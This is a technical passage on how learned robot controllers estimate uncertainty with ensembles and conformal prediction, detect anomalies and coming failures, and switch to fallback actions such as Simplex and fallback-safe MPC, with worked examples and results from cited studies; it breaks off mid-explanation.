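An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same task. For a robot, each network predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. Each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order, often with a different random subset left out. Training leads the networks to similar predictions where data are plentiful, but does not constrain them to agree elsewhere. The spread of their predictions therefore gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

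If each network outputs probabilities, its own prediction can already contain some doubt. Entropy, measured in bits, makes it possible to separate that doubt from the disagreement between networks. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has zero. Now pick one of $M$ networks at random and draw an outcome from its prediction $p_i$. To someone who doesn't know which network was picked, the outcome follows the average prediction $\bar p$, with entropy $H(\bar p)$. That is the total uncertainty. Someone who does know faces an entropy of $H(p_i)$, or on average $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$. This part would remain even if the right network were known, so it counts as aleatoric. The difference is how much one would learn about the outcome from finding out which network to believe:

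$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{epistemic}$

It is never negative, because averaging predictions can only blur them. Two models of a coin show how it behaves:

| Probability of heads in each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
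| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. In the first, both models predict a fair coin, and if they are right, more tosses will not reduce the uncertainty. In the second, both models predict a heavily biased coin but in opposite directions, and a few tosses would show which direction is correct.

The third row shows how an ensemble can fail. If the coin always lands tails, both models are wrong, but their disagreement is still zero. Disagreement measures how much the networks' predictions differ, which is informative about their error only if they make different mistakes. Networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistakes.

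For quantities such as positions, variance replaces entropy. The total variance is the average of the networks' own variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their mean predictions (the epistemic part). Suppose two networks predict that the cart will stop after 1.0 and 1.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The aleatoric part is 25 square centimetres and the epistemic part is 100. If each network outputs only a single number, the aleatoric part is missing.

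That omission may explain a result from Ataei and Dhiman's curve-fitting test, which compared an ensemble with a direct estimator, a second network trained to predict the first network's errors. The ensemble's error bars were better calibrated outside the range of the training data, and the direct estimator's were better calibrated within it. Their own method combines the two.

| Method | Calibration error within the training range | Calibration error outside it |
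|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Direct estimator | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Both combined | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| Gaussian process | 0.069 | 0.152 |

Lower values are better. A one-dimensional curve is an easy case, and the combination may not do as well on a robot with dozens of sensor readings.

### Conformal prediction

Gaussian processes and ensembles both produce an error bar without any promise about how often the truth falls inside it, unless their assumptions happen to hold. Conformal prediction adds such a promise to any predictor, however poor, by checking it against data that it has not seen. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the recipe. For the cart's stopping distance and an error rate of 10%, it runs as follows:

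1. Train a model on some of the recorded runs and keep 19 others aside.
2. For each of the 19, record the gap between the predicted and actual stopping distance.
3. Sort the 19 gaps and take the 18th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new run, report the model's prediction plus or minus the threshold.

If the 18th smallest error is 12 centimetres and the model predicts a stop after one metre, the interval runs from 88 to 112 centimetres. In general, with $n$ held-out errors and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the error at rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so the rank is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

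The 10% figure assumes that the 20 runs, 19 old and one new, are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st (smallest) to 20th (largest). The interval misses only if the new error ranks 19th or 20th, and the chance of that is 2 in 20 (ignoring ties). This chance doesn't depend on the quality of the model, although a bad model gets a wide interval.

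This guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, each with a new set of 19 runs and a new case. A robot gets only one calibration set, and its coverage with that set may be below the average. For independent runs, Angelopoulos and colleagues derive how much the true coverage varies between calibration sets. Their formula implies that with 19 errors, about 42% of calibration sets give less than 90% coverage, and about 8% give less than 80%. With 999 errors, the coverage is typically within about a percentage point of the target. Stricter targets also have a higher minimum amount of data. Coverage of 99% requires at least 99 held-out errors, and 99.9% requires at least 999, because with fewer the recipe returns an infinite interval.

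The coverage guarantee also holds only on average, not in each particular case. Suppose nine in ten runs take place on a clean floor and one in ten on a dusty floor. An interval that is right on every clean run and wrong on every dusty run still has 90% coverage. Engineers who know about the dust can calibrate separately for each floor if they have enough runs on both, but they cannot do this for every possible condition. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage in each particular case is to return every possible answer.

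Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in robotics. It fails if the brakes wear out between calibration and use. Consecutive moments of one run don't satisfy it either, because an error at one moment tends to carry over into the next. A safety filter can break it too, by steering the robot into situations that the calibration runs never reached.

Conformal prediction also works with other measures of error. For instance, dividing each prediction error by an ensemble's spread gives intervals that widen where the networks disagree. The organisers of a workshop at RSS 2025, a robotics conference, asked whether such statistical tools are "ultimately wrappers around heuristic measures of uncertainty". In this use they are, because the conformal step sets how often the intervals miss on average, while the heuristic determines whether they are wider where the predictions are less accurate.

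### Adjusting the threshold as errors come in

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without exchangeability by letting the threshold move. Their method makes an interval, waits to see the true outcome, and then updates a working error rate $\alpha_t$:

$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$

The target rate $\alpha$ stays fixed, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is the value that a fraction $\alpha_{t+1}$ of past errors exceeded, so lowering this working rate widens the interval. With a 10% target and the step size $\gamma = 0.005$ that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits offset one miss, as a 10% error rate requires.

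The long-run guarantee follows from this bookkeeping. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite, so the next outcome cannot miss and the rate rises again. Above one, the interval is empty, every outcome misses and the rate falls. The rate is therefore stuck between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and hits and misses must nearly balance. After $T$ steps,

$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \leq \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$

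This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent. In one test, a fixed threshold failed to cover the swings in Fannie Mae's share price during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive threshold kept its coverage close to the target.

This long-run guarantee may tighten too slowly for a robot. Starting from $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$. After 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 28%. That limit takes about seven and a half minutes to fall below 12%. A step size of 0.05 speeds this up tenfold, but then three misses in a row are enough to make the interval infinite, and a filter that plans for everything in the interval would reject every action. The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so they could all fall in the few seconds when the robot is next to an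 obstacle.

### How well the estimates hold up on robot models

An uncertainty estimate for a dynamics model can rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, and it can give the size of the likely error. A runtime monitor can work with a good ranking alone, but a safety calculation that adds a margin for error also needs the size.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published model that predicts a four-legged robot's motion from its joint readings, using disagreement among a five-member ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but understated their size. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. It did so only 16% of the time after one step and 4.6% at 100 steps.

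The ensemble's design caused part of the problem. The five members shared 89% of their parameters, so errors from the shared part did not show up as differences between their predictions. The software also fed their average prediction back to all of them at each step, which kept their predictions from diverging as the real errors accumulated. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. Rescaling the error bars separately for each forecast length, much as conformal prediction would, brought one-standard-deviation coverage close to 68%. Large errors remained more common than the rescaled error bars implied, and the rescaling gave mixed results for models tested on runs they had not trained on. The data cover one robot with one gait, and Singh did not test how much the faulty error bars would harm a policy.

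World models that work from images have a further problem. They judge a plan by predicting one step, using that prediction as the next starting point, and repeating. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) examined how an ensemble's disagreement changes over 50 such steps, using the architecture behind Dreamer, a widely used family of world models. They tested it on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run. They started some predictions from familiar states and others from states where disagreement was high, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body went.

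When predictions began from unfamiliar states, the networks' disagreement started high, as it should. Within a few steps, it fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the predicted body positions kept drifting away from the true ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions slide back towards situations common in its training data, whether or not the real robot would end up there. The networks then agree because those situations are familiar. Since the training data came to contain a lot of successful behaviour, the model also overestimated how well its plans would go. Berger and colleagues measured the gap between falling disagreement and growing error, but their evidence for the attractor is mostly visual, from plots of the model's internal states, and they present it as an observation.

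This result may not carry over to other kinds of world model. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) used a model built on a fixed, pre-trained image encoder for a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. Disagreement within the ensemble kept growing over 50 steps, but it became less useful for ranking errors. Its rank correlation with the real error in the block's position fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness away from familiar behaviour. With a comparable ensemble, disagreement ranked errors well when actions came from a policy trained for the task (0.678), but the result was inconclusive when actions were random (0.027).

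The most worrying result is that disagreement between the networks fell when the physics changed. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery partway through a run, one-step errors grew to 2.79 times their normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. A change in lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal. They traced this to the networks' neglect of motion. Each network received three successive frames, but removing all motion from the earlier frames made almost no difference to its predictions. A slippery floor shows up only in how the block moves between frames, so it did not make the networks' predictions diverge, and a more varied ensemble would probably not help. Khan and Šiljak had only three networks, trained far more briefly than the original model, but they found the same neglect of motion in the original.

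Prediction errors measured after the fact did roughly double on the slippery floor. This favours methods that learn from observed errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) feeds such errors into adaptive conformal inference to make a safety filter more cautious. But the robot must take a step before it can find out that its prediction was wrong.

### What an uncertainty number leaves out

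Even a perfectly calibrated estimate would not show whether an outcome the robot cannot predict is dangerous. If half the networks in an ensemble predict that the Jenga tower will fall and half predict that it will stand, their disagreement is as high as it can be. It would be just as high if they were split over which way up a loose block will land on the table, which hardly matters. The robot needs a failure set to distinguish the two cases, and none of the three methods contains one.

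Like the delivery drone's alarm, the uncertainty estimate also doesn't specify which action to take. Choosing the available action with the lowest uncertainty would be a poor rule, because a predictable outcome can still be harmful. For example, hitting the tower as hard as possible is one of the arm's most predictable options, but it would knock the tower down.

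## How a robot detects anomalies and coming failures

Engineers who certify a vehicle start by listing what can go wrong. For a lorry on a motorway, the list might include a car cutting in from the left. The engineers note the possible harms, decide how much risk society will accept (say, one death in 100 million hours) and test the design until it meets that figure. As Dietterich (2025) argues in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, this process manages known hazards, but a system in an open world will also encounter hazards that nobody listed. A safety filter has the same limit, since its failure set contains only the failures people thought to include. Optimising a design for cost and weight makes the problem worse, because it tends to leave the design robust only to the hazards the engineers considered.

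Dietterich wants operators to count anomalies and near misses, which can expose a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses go unrecorded. If a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car may log a two-metre gap and no problem. Anomaly detection has improved a great deal, but "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty", partly because a neural network learns only the features its training task requires. Dietterich describes an image classifier that was trained on six kinds of picture and then given four new kinds. The network's internal representations of many new pictures were close to those of known ones, so a detector that measured distances between representations could not pick them out.

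### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

Novelty is also a poor measure of danger. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that some unfamiliar data are harmless and some familiar data are unsafe. They would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions. Sinha and colleagues consider the whole robot, so an error matters to them if it degrades what the robot does. Whether it does depends partly on speed, because a fast drone that misses an obstacle in a single image may have no time to avoid it. It also depends on whether errors cluster. A drone whose vision system learned from daytime images will make errors all night, though it might tolerate the same errors if they were scattered over many flights.

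*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) shows in a simulated experiment that a detector can raise false alarms when it treats unfamiliar scenes as failures. Two mobile robot arms had to close a box whose size differed from those in their training data. They still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared camera images with those from earlier successes raised an alarm in every run, including the successful ones. A detector that instead checked whether the policy's plans were consistent caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm in 93% of the successes. With boxes of familiar sizes, the policy failed in 9% of runs, and one of the three image-based detectors missed three-quarters of those failures.

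### What the detectors measure

Most of these monitors compute a score at every step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold from successful runs, often by conformal prediction, so that only a chosen share of such runs triggers an alarm. Monitors differ mainly in what the score measures.

A detector can measure how unusual the robot's observations are. Some detectors compress an observation, rebuild it and treat a large rebuilding error as a sign of unfamiliarity. FAIL-Detect, introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), instead estimates the density of the data. It learns only from successful runs, because failures are hard to record and no collection covers every kind. A network learns to turn observations from these runs into noise with a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero. Unfamiliar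 observations tend to land farther from zero than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from zero. The threshold varies over the run because normal scores change as the task proceeds.

Xu and colleagues tested this score and eight others on four simulated tasks, then tested all but one, which was too slow, on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, so guessing scores 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures slightly overstate what an engineer can expect, because the engineer has to choose a score before seeing which one works best. When the real robot faced a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes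 led to alarms in nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but someone must first collect those runs.

Agia's consistency detector, called STAC, measures the policy's plans. Many learned policies output a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. A policy in familiar territory will normally keep to the side of an obstacle it has chosen, whereas a confused one may switch back and forth. Comparing two single plans would be misleading, because a policy with two good routes may pick between them at random. STAC therefore samples many plans at each replanning and measures the statistical distance $D$ between successive collections. It adds these distances up over the run:

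$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D(P_{i-1},\, Q_i)$

Here $j$ is the number of replannings so far. $P_{i-1}$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in the earlier plans, and $Q_i$ is the distribution of the same actions in the later ones. The alarm threshold is the total that 95% of successful runs stay below.

STAC cannot detect a robot that is consistently wrong. A stalled arm may produce the same plan every time, and in simulated tests that mostly provoked such failures, STAC caught only 44% of them. Agia added a vision-language model that uses a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to judge whether the robot is making progress. The video was essential in the box-closing tests, where GPT-4o classified every run as a failure from a single image but correctly classified 91% of the successful runs from video. Its replies took 14 seconds on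 average, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs an urgent response.

The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either detector does. In the simulated tests on stalled and straying robots, it caught 93% of failures, at the cost of a 7% rise in false alarms. Agia also tested it on a real robot that pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Mean time to alarm (s) |
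|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 |

The two detectors missed different failures, which supports using both. But twenty runs is a small sample, and Agia set STAC's threshold from only ten successful runs. With ten calibration runs, the lowest false alarm rate that conformal prediction can guarantee is one in eleven successful runs. Guaranteeing one in twenty would require at least 19 calibration runs.

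The internal activity of a vision-language-action model also contains signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the activity of such a model's last layer, using recordings labeled only as successes or failures. Plots show that the activity in failed runs from different tasks drifts into the same region. In one run, it entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. A single detector can therefore work on tasks it was not trained on. On new simulated tasks, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. The model's confidence in its outputs was a weak signal, at 54% to 62%, where chance is 50%. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, whereas sampling ten plans made the policies 1.5 to 2.2 times slower.

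*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) monitors a humanoid's movement 50 times a second. A neural network with a memory of recent readings learns from simulation how the robot normally moves. At each step, it outputs an expected value and a spread for every reading, such as a joint's angle or speed, and a score measures how improbable the actual readings are. For walking, the network predicts the next readings from the previous readings and action. For other tasks, it compresses and rebuilds the current readings. The system raises an alarm if any single reading or the average score is far outside its normal range. Checking readings separately helped considerably in simulation, because a fault often affects only a few of them.

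Munn and colleagues ran 78 trials on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. In 63 of them, they introduced a fault or disturbance, such as a push, an extra load, a delayed signal or a failed motor. The monitor, combined with a simple range check, detected 56 of the 63 (89%), while three standard detectors each detected between 26% and 29%. It raised one false alarm in the 15 normal trials, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 32%. The trials tested whether the monitor detected disturbances, not whether it could predict that the robot would fail.

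### How many alarms are real

In those trials, 56 of the monitor's 57 alarms were real. That share is so high partly because four trials in five contained a disturbance. A robot in regular use should fail far less often, and the share of real alarms falls with the failure rate. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calculate it with Bayes' rule:

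$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of successful runs in which it raises an alarm.

Suppose 1 run in 200 fails, and a detector catches 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 20,000 runs, 100 fail and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 19,900 succeed, but 199 of them raise an alarm. Only 90 of the 289 alarms, or 31%, are real. The same detector looks very different at other failure rates:

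| Share of runs that fail | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 31% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4% |

Researchers often test detectors at failure rates near the top of this table because they need enough failures to measure performance. If a disturbance occurred in 1 of every 200 runs, only 6% of the humanoid monitor's alarms would be real, based on its hardware results.

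When failures are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector in the example caught every failure, that share would rise only from 31% to 33%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.45%. In simulation, Munn and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.5% per episode, and their monitor still caught 72% of anomalies, against 38% for the best alternative. If 1 in 200 episodes had an anomaly, about 42% of the monitor's alarms would be real.

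Whether 31% is good enough depends on the response to an alarm. Two false alarms for each real one are tolerable if the robot only pauses for a second, but an F-16 pilot said that a single false fly-up would make pilots switch off Auto GCAS.

Conformal thresholds usually limit false alarms but don't guarantee that a detector will catch any particular share of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues choose a threshold that meets targets for both, which also gives a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real. That limit was between 58% and 71% in their tests, but failures were common. If only 1 run in 200 failed, a detector with a 15% false-alarm rate, one of their targets, would catch every failure at best, and still only about 3% of its alarms would be real. An advantage of their method is that it can return no threshold when the data do not support the targets, as happened in 4 to 7 of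 14 test configurations, depending on the target. When it did return one, both targets held every time on familiar tasks, but the false-alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of cases on new tasks.

### False alarms at 50 steps a second

A false-alarm rate per run can hide a very strict requirement on each step. A monitor that checks a robot 50 times a second makes 3,000 checks in a minute. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that minute is

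$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% per minute, the chance per check must be about 1 in 300,000. Even then, a robot that did one-minute tasks for eight hours would raise about five false alarms a day. If 1 task in 200 failed and the detector caught 90% of failures, it would also raise about two correct alarms a day.

In practice, successive checks are correlated, because an odd reading tends to last for several steps. False alarms therefore cluster, and fewer runs contain one than the formula implies. Even with correlation, the chance of a false alarm during a run cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each check, so a false-alarm chance of 1 in 300,000 per check is always strict enough for a one-minute run.

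A threshold for such a rare event is hard to calibrate. Munn and colleagues used three normal one-minute runs, or 9,000 steps in total, which is far too few to observe an event that happens once in 300,000 steps. They set each reading's threshold five standard deviations above the highest score in those runs. This rule is practical but has no guarantee, and their one false alarm on hardware came during a ten-minute run, ten times as long as any calibration run.

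Another remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, as STAC and FAIL-Detect do. Their guarantees then limit the chance of any false alarm during a successful run, however many checks it contains. These guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and they do not cover a robot that works for much longer. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for several consecutive frames. This prevents single noisy frames from triggering alarms but adds a short delay, about a tenth of a second for five frames at 50 checks a second.

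### Warning time

Even a perfectly accurate monitor is useless if it raises its alarms after the damage is done. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to catch failures earlier by checking actions before the robot takes them. An arm may look fine even though its next movement will ruin the task. Their detector scores the current camera image, while a second network predicts how the detector's internal code will change after the proposed actions and scores that prediction too. Like the switching filter that looked 0.2 seconds ahead for the cart, this method predicts what comes next, but it uses a learned network instead of equations. The predictor does use the proposed actions,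 since its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67% when Liu and colleagues swapped in actions from another run of the same task.

They also measured when each detector first raised an alarm in a failed run, as a fraction of the run's length, and counted a missed failure as 1. The detectors included Diff-DAgger, which measures the policy's uncertainty about its actions, and FIPER, which combines a similar measure with how unfamiliar the images are. Another was RND, which trains one network to copy another's random outputs on familiar data and treats copying errors as a sign of unfamiliarity.

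| Policy | Detector | Balanced accuracy | First alarm (fraction of run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 80.8% | 0.81 |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 77.0% | 0.33 |
| π0 | Diff-DAgger | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| π0 | RND | 87.4% | 0.41 |
| π0 | ReAP | 86.5% | 0.40 |

Diff-DAgger raised alarms early but was barely more accurate than guessing, while FIPER was accurate but raised them late. On OpenVLA, ReAP was slightly less accurate but raised alarms much earlier. On π0, it performed about the same as RND. On three real-world tasks, including folding cloth and stacking plates, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%.

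Run length can distort such comparisons. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one often continues until time runs out. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a test in which counting the action sequences so far separated failures from successes perfectly. In the same work, a progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, after controlling for how much of each run it had observed. Scores that add up over time, such as STAC's, are especially vulnerable because longer runs give them more time to reach the threshold. *EgoOddball* recommends comparing alarms over the same window of observation.

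An alarm halfway through a run may still come after the robot has dropped the object. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model label the moment in each failed run when the mistake became apparent, or when a person would have taken over. They counted only alarms raised no later than that moment. *SAFE* trains on entire failed runs, including the part after the mistake, which may teach a detector to recognise a dropped cup more than a loosening grip. Like *SAFE*, Podolinsky and colleagues' detector reads a policy's internal features, but it learns from failed runs only up to the mistake.

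The measure averages the share of failures caught in time over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that flagged runs at random from the first step would score 20. On simulated tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill, the new detector scored 39 and the stronger version of *SAFE* scored 30. When the tasks were new but the skills could be familiar, both scored about 40. On a real robot with a new task, they scored 26 and 25, so neither did much better than random flagging.

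The definition of "early" can change which detector looks best. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the actions a policy outputs, and it reports earlier and more accurate alarms than *SAFE*, measuring earliness against the length of the run. When Podolinsky and colleagues measured both detectors against the labelled moment of failure, ActProbe scored lower than both versions of SAFE on new tasks in all five simulated settings. Different policies and tasks may partly explain the reversal, and each group was also promoting its own detector.

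Even an alarm before the labelled moment can be too late for the robot to respond. At 2 metres per second, the cart needs a metre to stop. An alarm 0.3 seconds before it reaches the wall would count as early, but the cart would still crash because it would be only 0.6 metres away.

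## From an alarm to a safe action

The loosest way to connect a detector to a controller is to prepare a fallback in advance and run it whenever the alarm goes off. This can work well on a slow task. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a robot that packs reels while a learned monitor checks for failures and triggers predefined recovery motions. In 40 real trials, the robot had 18 failures. The monitor detected 15, the recovery motions fixed 13, and the robot completed 35 trials. No false alarm triggered a recovery.

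In that system, engineers had decided beforehand what the robot should do after an alarm. Often no single response is right for every case. *ForkCast* (2026) gives the example of an arm that loses track of its target. Changing the camera view may help if something is hiding the target, and correcting the arm's motion may help if the target has moved. In principle, the detector could also choose the response by scoring each available action and taking the one with the lowest alarm score.

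### Recognising danger and ranking actions

Bolla tested this idea on vision-language-action models, whose output is partly random, so the same model can produce a safe plan and an unsafe one in the same situation. At each decision, Bolla drew 16 plans from one such model, π0.5, each covering the next half-second, and used a simulator to label each plan as safe or unsafe.

Bolla then used the labels from 46,202 decisions to train six critics, networks that predict the probability that a plan will violate a safety constraint. Such predictions are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Across all decisions, the five critics that received both the situation and the plan scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The sixth received only the situation and scored 0.864, matching the best of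 the five. When Bolla compared only the 16 plans available at a single moment, the five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing.

One critic can get both results. Suppose 12 of 16 plans are unsafe when a glass stands beside the gripper, and 1 of 16 when the table is nearly empty. Suppose also that a critic ignores the differences between plans, giving every plan in the first scene the same high score and every plan in the second the same low score. Its AUROC over all 32 plans is 0.86 (counting ties as half), but it cannot help the robot choose a plan in either scene, because the 16 scores there are identical.

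Learned models that predict the outcome of each plan did no better. A network trained to predict how the objects would move scored 0.571 within a decision. Bolla also read object positions from a video model's predictions. Using those positions to choose a plan gave a safe one 42% of the time, compared with 34% for choosing at random.

A robot can use a good enough world model to choose a safe action. Bolla built a filter that used the simulator itself as its world model. For each decision, the filter had 16 candidate plans. It copied the exact state, ran the proposed plan in the copy, and let the robot carry out the plan if there were no violations. Otherwise it simulated the other 15 plans and chose the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two fallback motions, lifting the gripper straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object not involved in the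 task. The share of episodes without a violation rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, two sets of simulated household tasks. On the longer LIBERO tasks, π0.5's share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. It completed 83.0% of tasks, down from 88.0%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

Choosing a safe plan also requires much more accurate information than detecting an unsafe one. When Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator's copy by a median of 2.35 millimetres on one group of tasks, the filter still recognised unsafe plans well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But its success rate at picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for a random pick. The filter tolerated larger errors on the longer tasks.

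Learned models may still be able to rank actions despite these results. The critics could learn ranking only from decisions that offered both safe and unsafe plans, and just 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions did. All the critics also learned from one policy's data, and every test took place in simulation. The filter with the exact simulator is too slow for practical use, because it took five to eight seconds whenever it had to compare plans, and the robot needs a decision every quarter of a second.

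Ranking may matter less than it first appears. In more than 40% of the decisions where π0.5 proposed an unsafe plan, Bolla found no safe one among 64 of the policy's plans. Bolla then tried a simpler filter that considered only the two fallback motions, not the policy's other plans. Its safety rate came within 0.8 points of the full filter's on one group of tasks and 3.5 points on the other. This supports preparing a fallback in advance, though the simpler filter still relied on an exact simulator to detect the danger and to check that the fallback would help.

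### A switch and a trusted backup

Long before robots ran on neural networks, control engineers had a design for responding to an alarm with a safe action, called the Simplex architecture. An unverified high-performance controller runs the machine, a simpler backup controller stands ready, and a decision module switches between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches to verifying such a system. In one, engineers verify the backup, the monitor and the switch. In the other, the backup can be unverified, but the system checks its plans while the machine runs, so that the machine can always revert to the latest plan that passed.

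In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the decision module switches to the backup as soon as the next action would take the machine outside the recoverable region. This region contains the states from which the backup is certain to keep the machine safe. The cart's switching filter works the same way, with full braking as its backup.

The main controller can operate only inside the region that engineers have certified, and a weak backup or a cautious proof makes that region smaller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for mobile robots by certifying several backups and switching safely between them as conditions change, which gives the learned controller a larger region to operate in.

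Replacing the Simplex switch with an anomaly detector removes the check on whether the backup would still work. The detector instead measures how unusual the camera image or the policy's behaviour is, and an unusual image can appear whether the robot has plenty of room to stop or none.

### How late an alarm can be

When the cart is 1.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, its safety value is 0.5 metres. If something goes wrong at that moment and the brakes act 0.3 seconds later, the cart travels 0.6 metres before it starts to slow. It then has 0.9 metres left for a stop that takes 1 metre, so it hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second.

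While the cart holds its speed $v$, a delay of $\tau$ seconds uses up $v\tau$ metres of margin. Full braking therefore works only if

$V \geq v\tau$

For this cart, the longest tolerable delay is 0.25 seconds. The delay includes the time for the camera to capture the problem, for the detector to process the image and for the motors to respond. It also includes any time the detector spends waiting for several suspicious frames in a row before it raises an alarm.

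A robot arm can also respond too late. *RESETTLE* (2026) describes a system that starts a recovery when the policy's sampled actions disagree. In one failed run, the recovery began after the arm had moved on from an object it had lost.

Raising the alarm sooner would help, but early detection has proved difficult. The alternative is to control the robot so that the fallback will still work whenever the alarm comes.

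### Planning so that the fallback stays possible

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents such a controller for robots that use a camera and a neural network to work out where they are. When the network fails, the robot loses its position estimate but can still use simpler sensors, such as those that measure a drone's tilt and speed. The fallback must use only those sensors to bring the robot into a recovery set, a group of states in which it can stay safe without the camera. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a set, as is an aircraft that has stopped on a runway.

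The controller is a form of model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans some distance ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Here it makes two plans at every step. The first does the task. The second reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, despite any wind and any camera error up to stated limits. Both plans must start with the same action:

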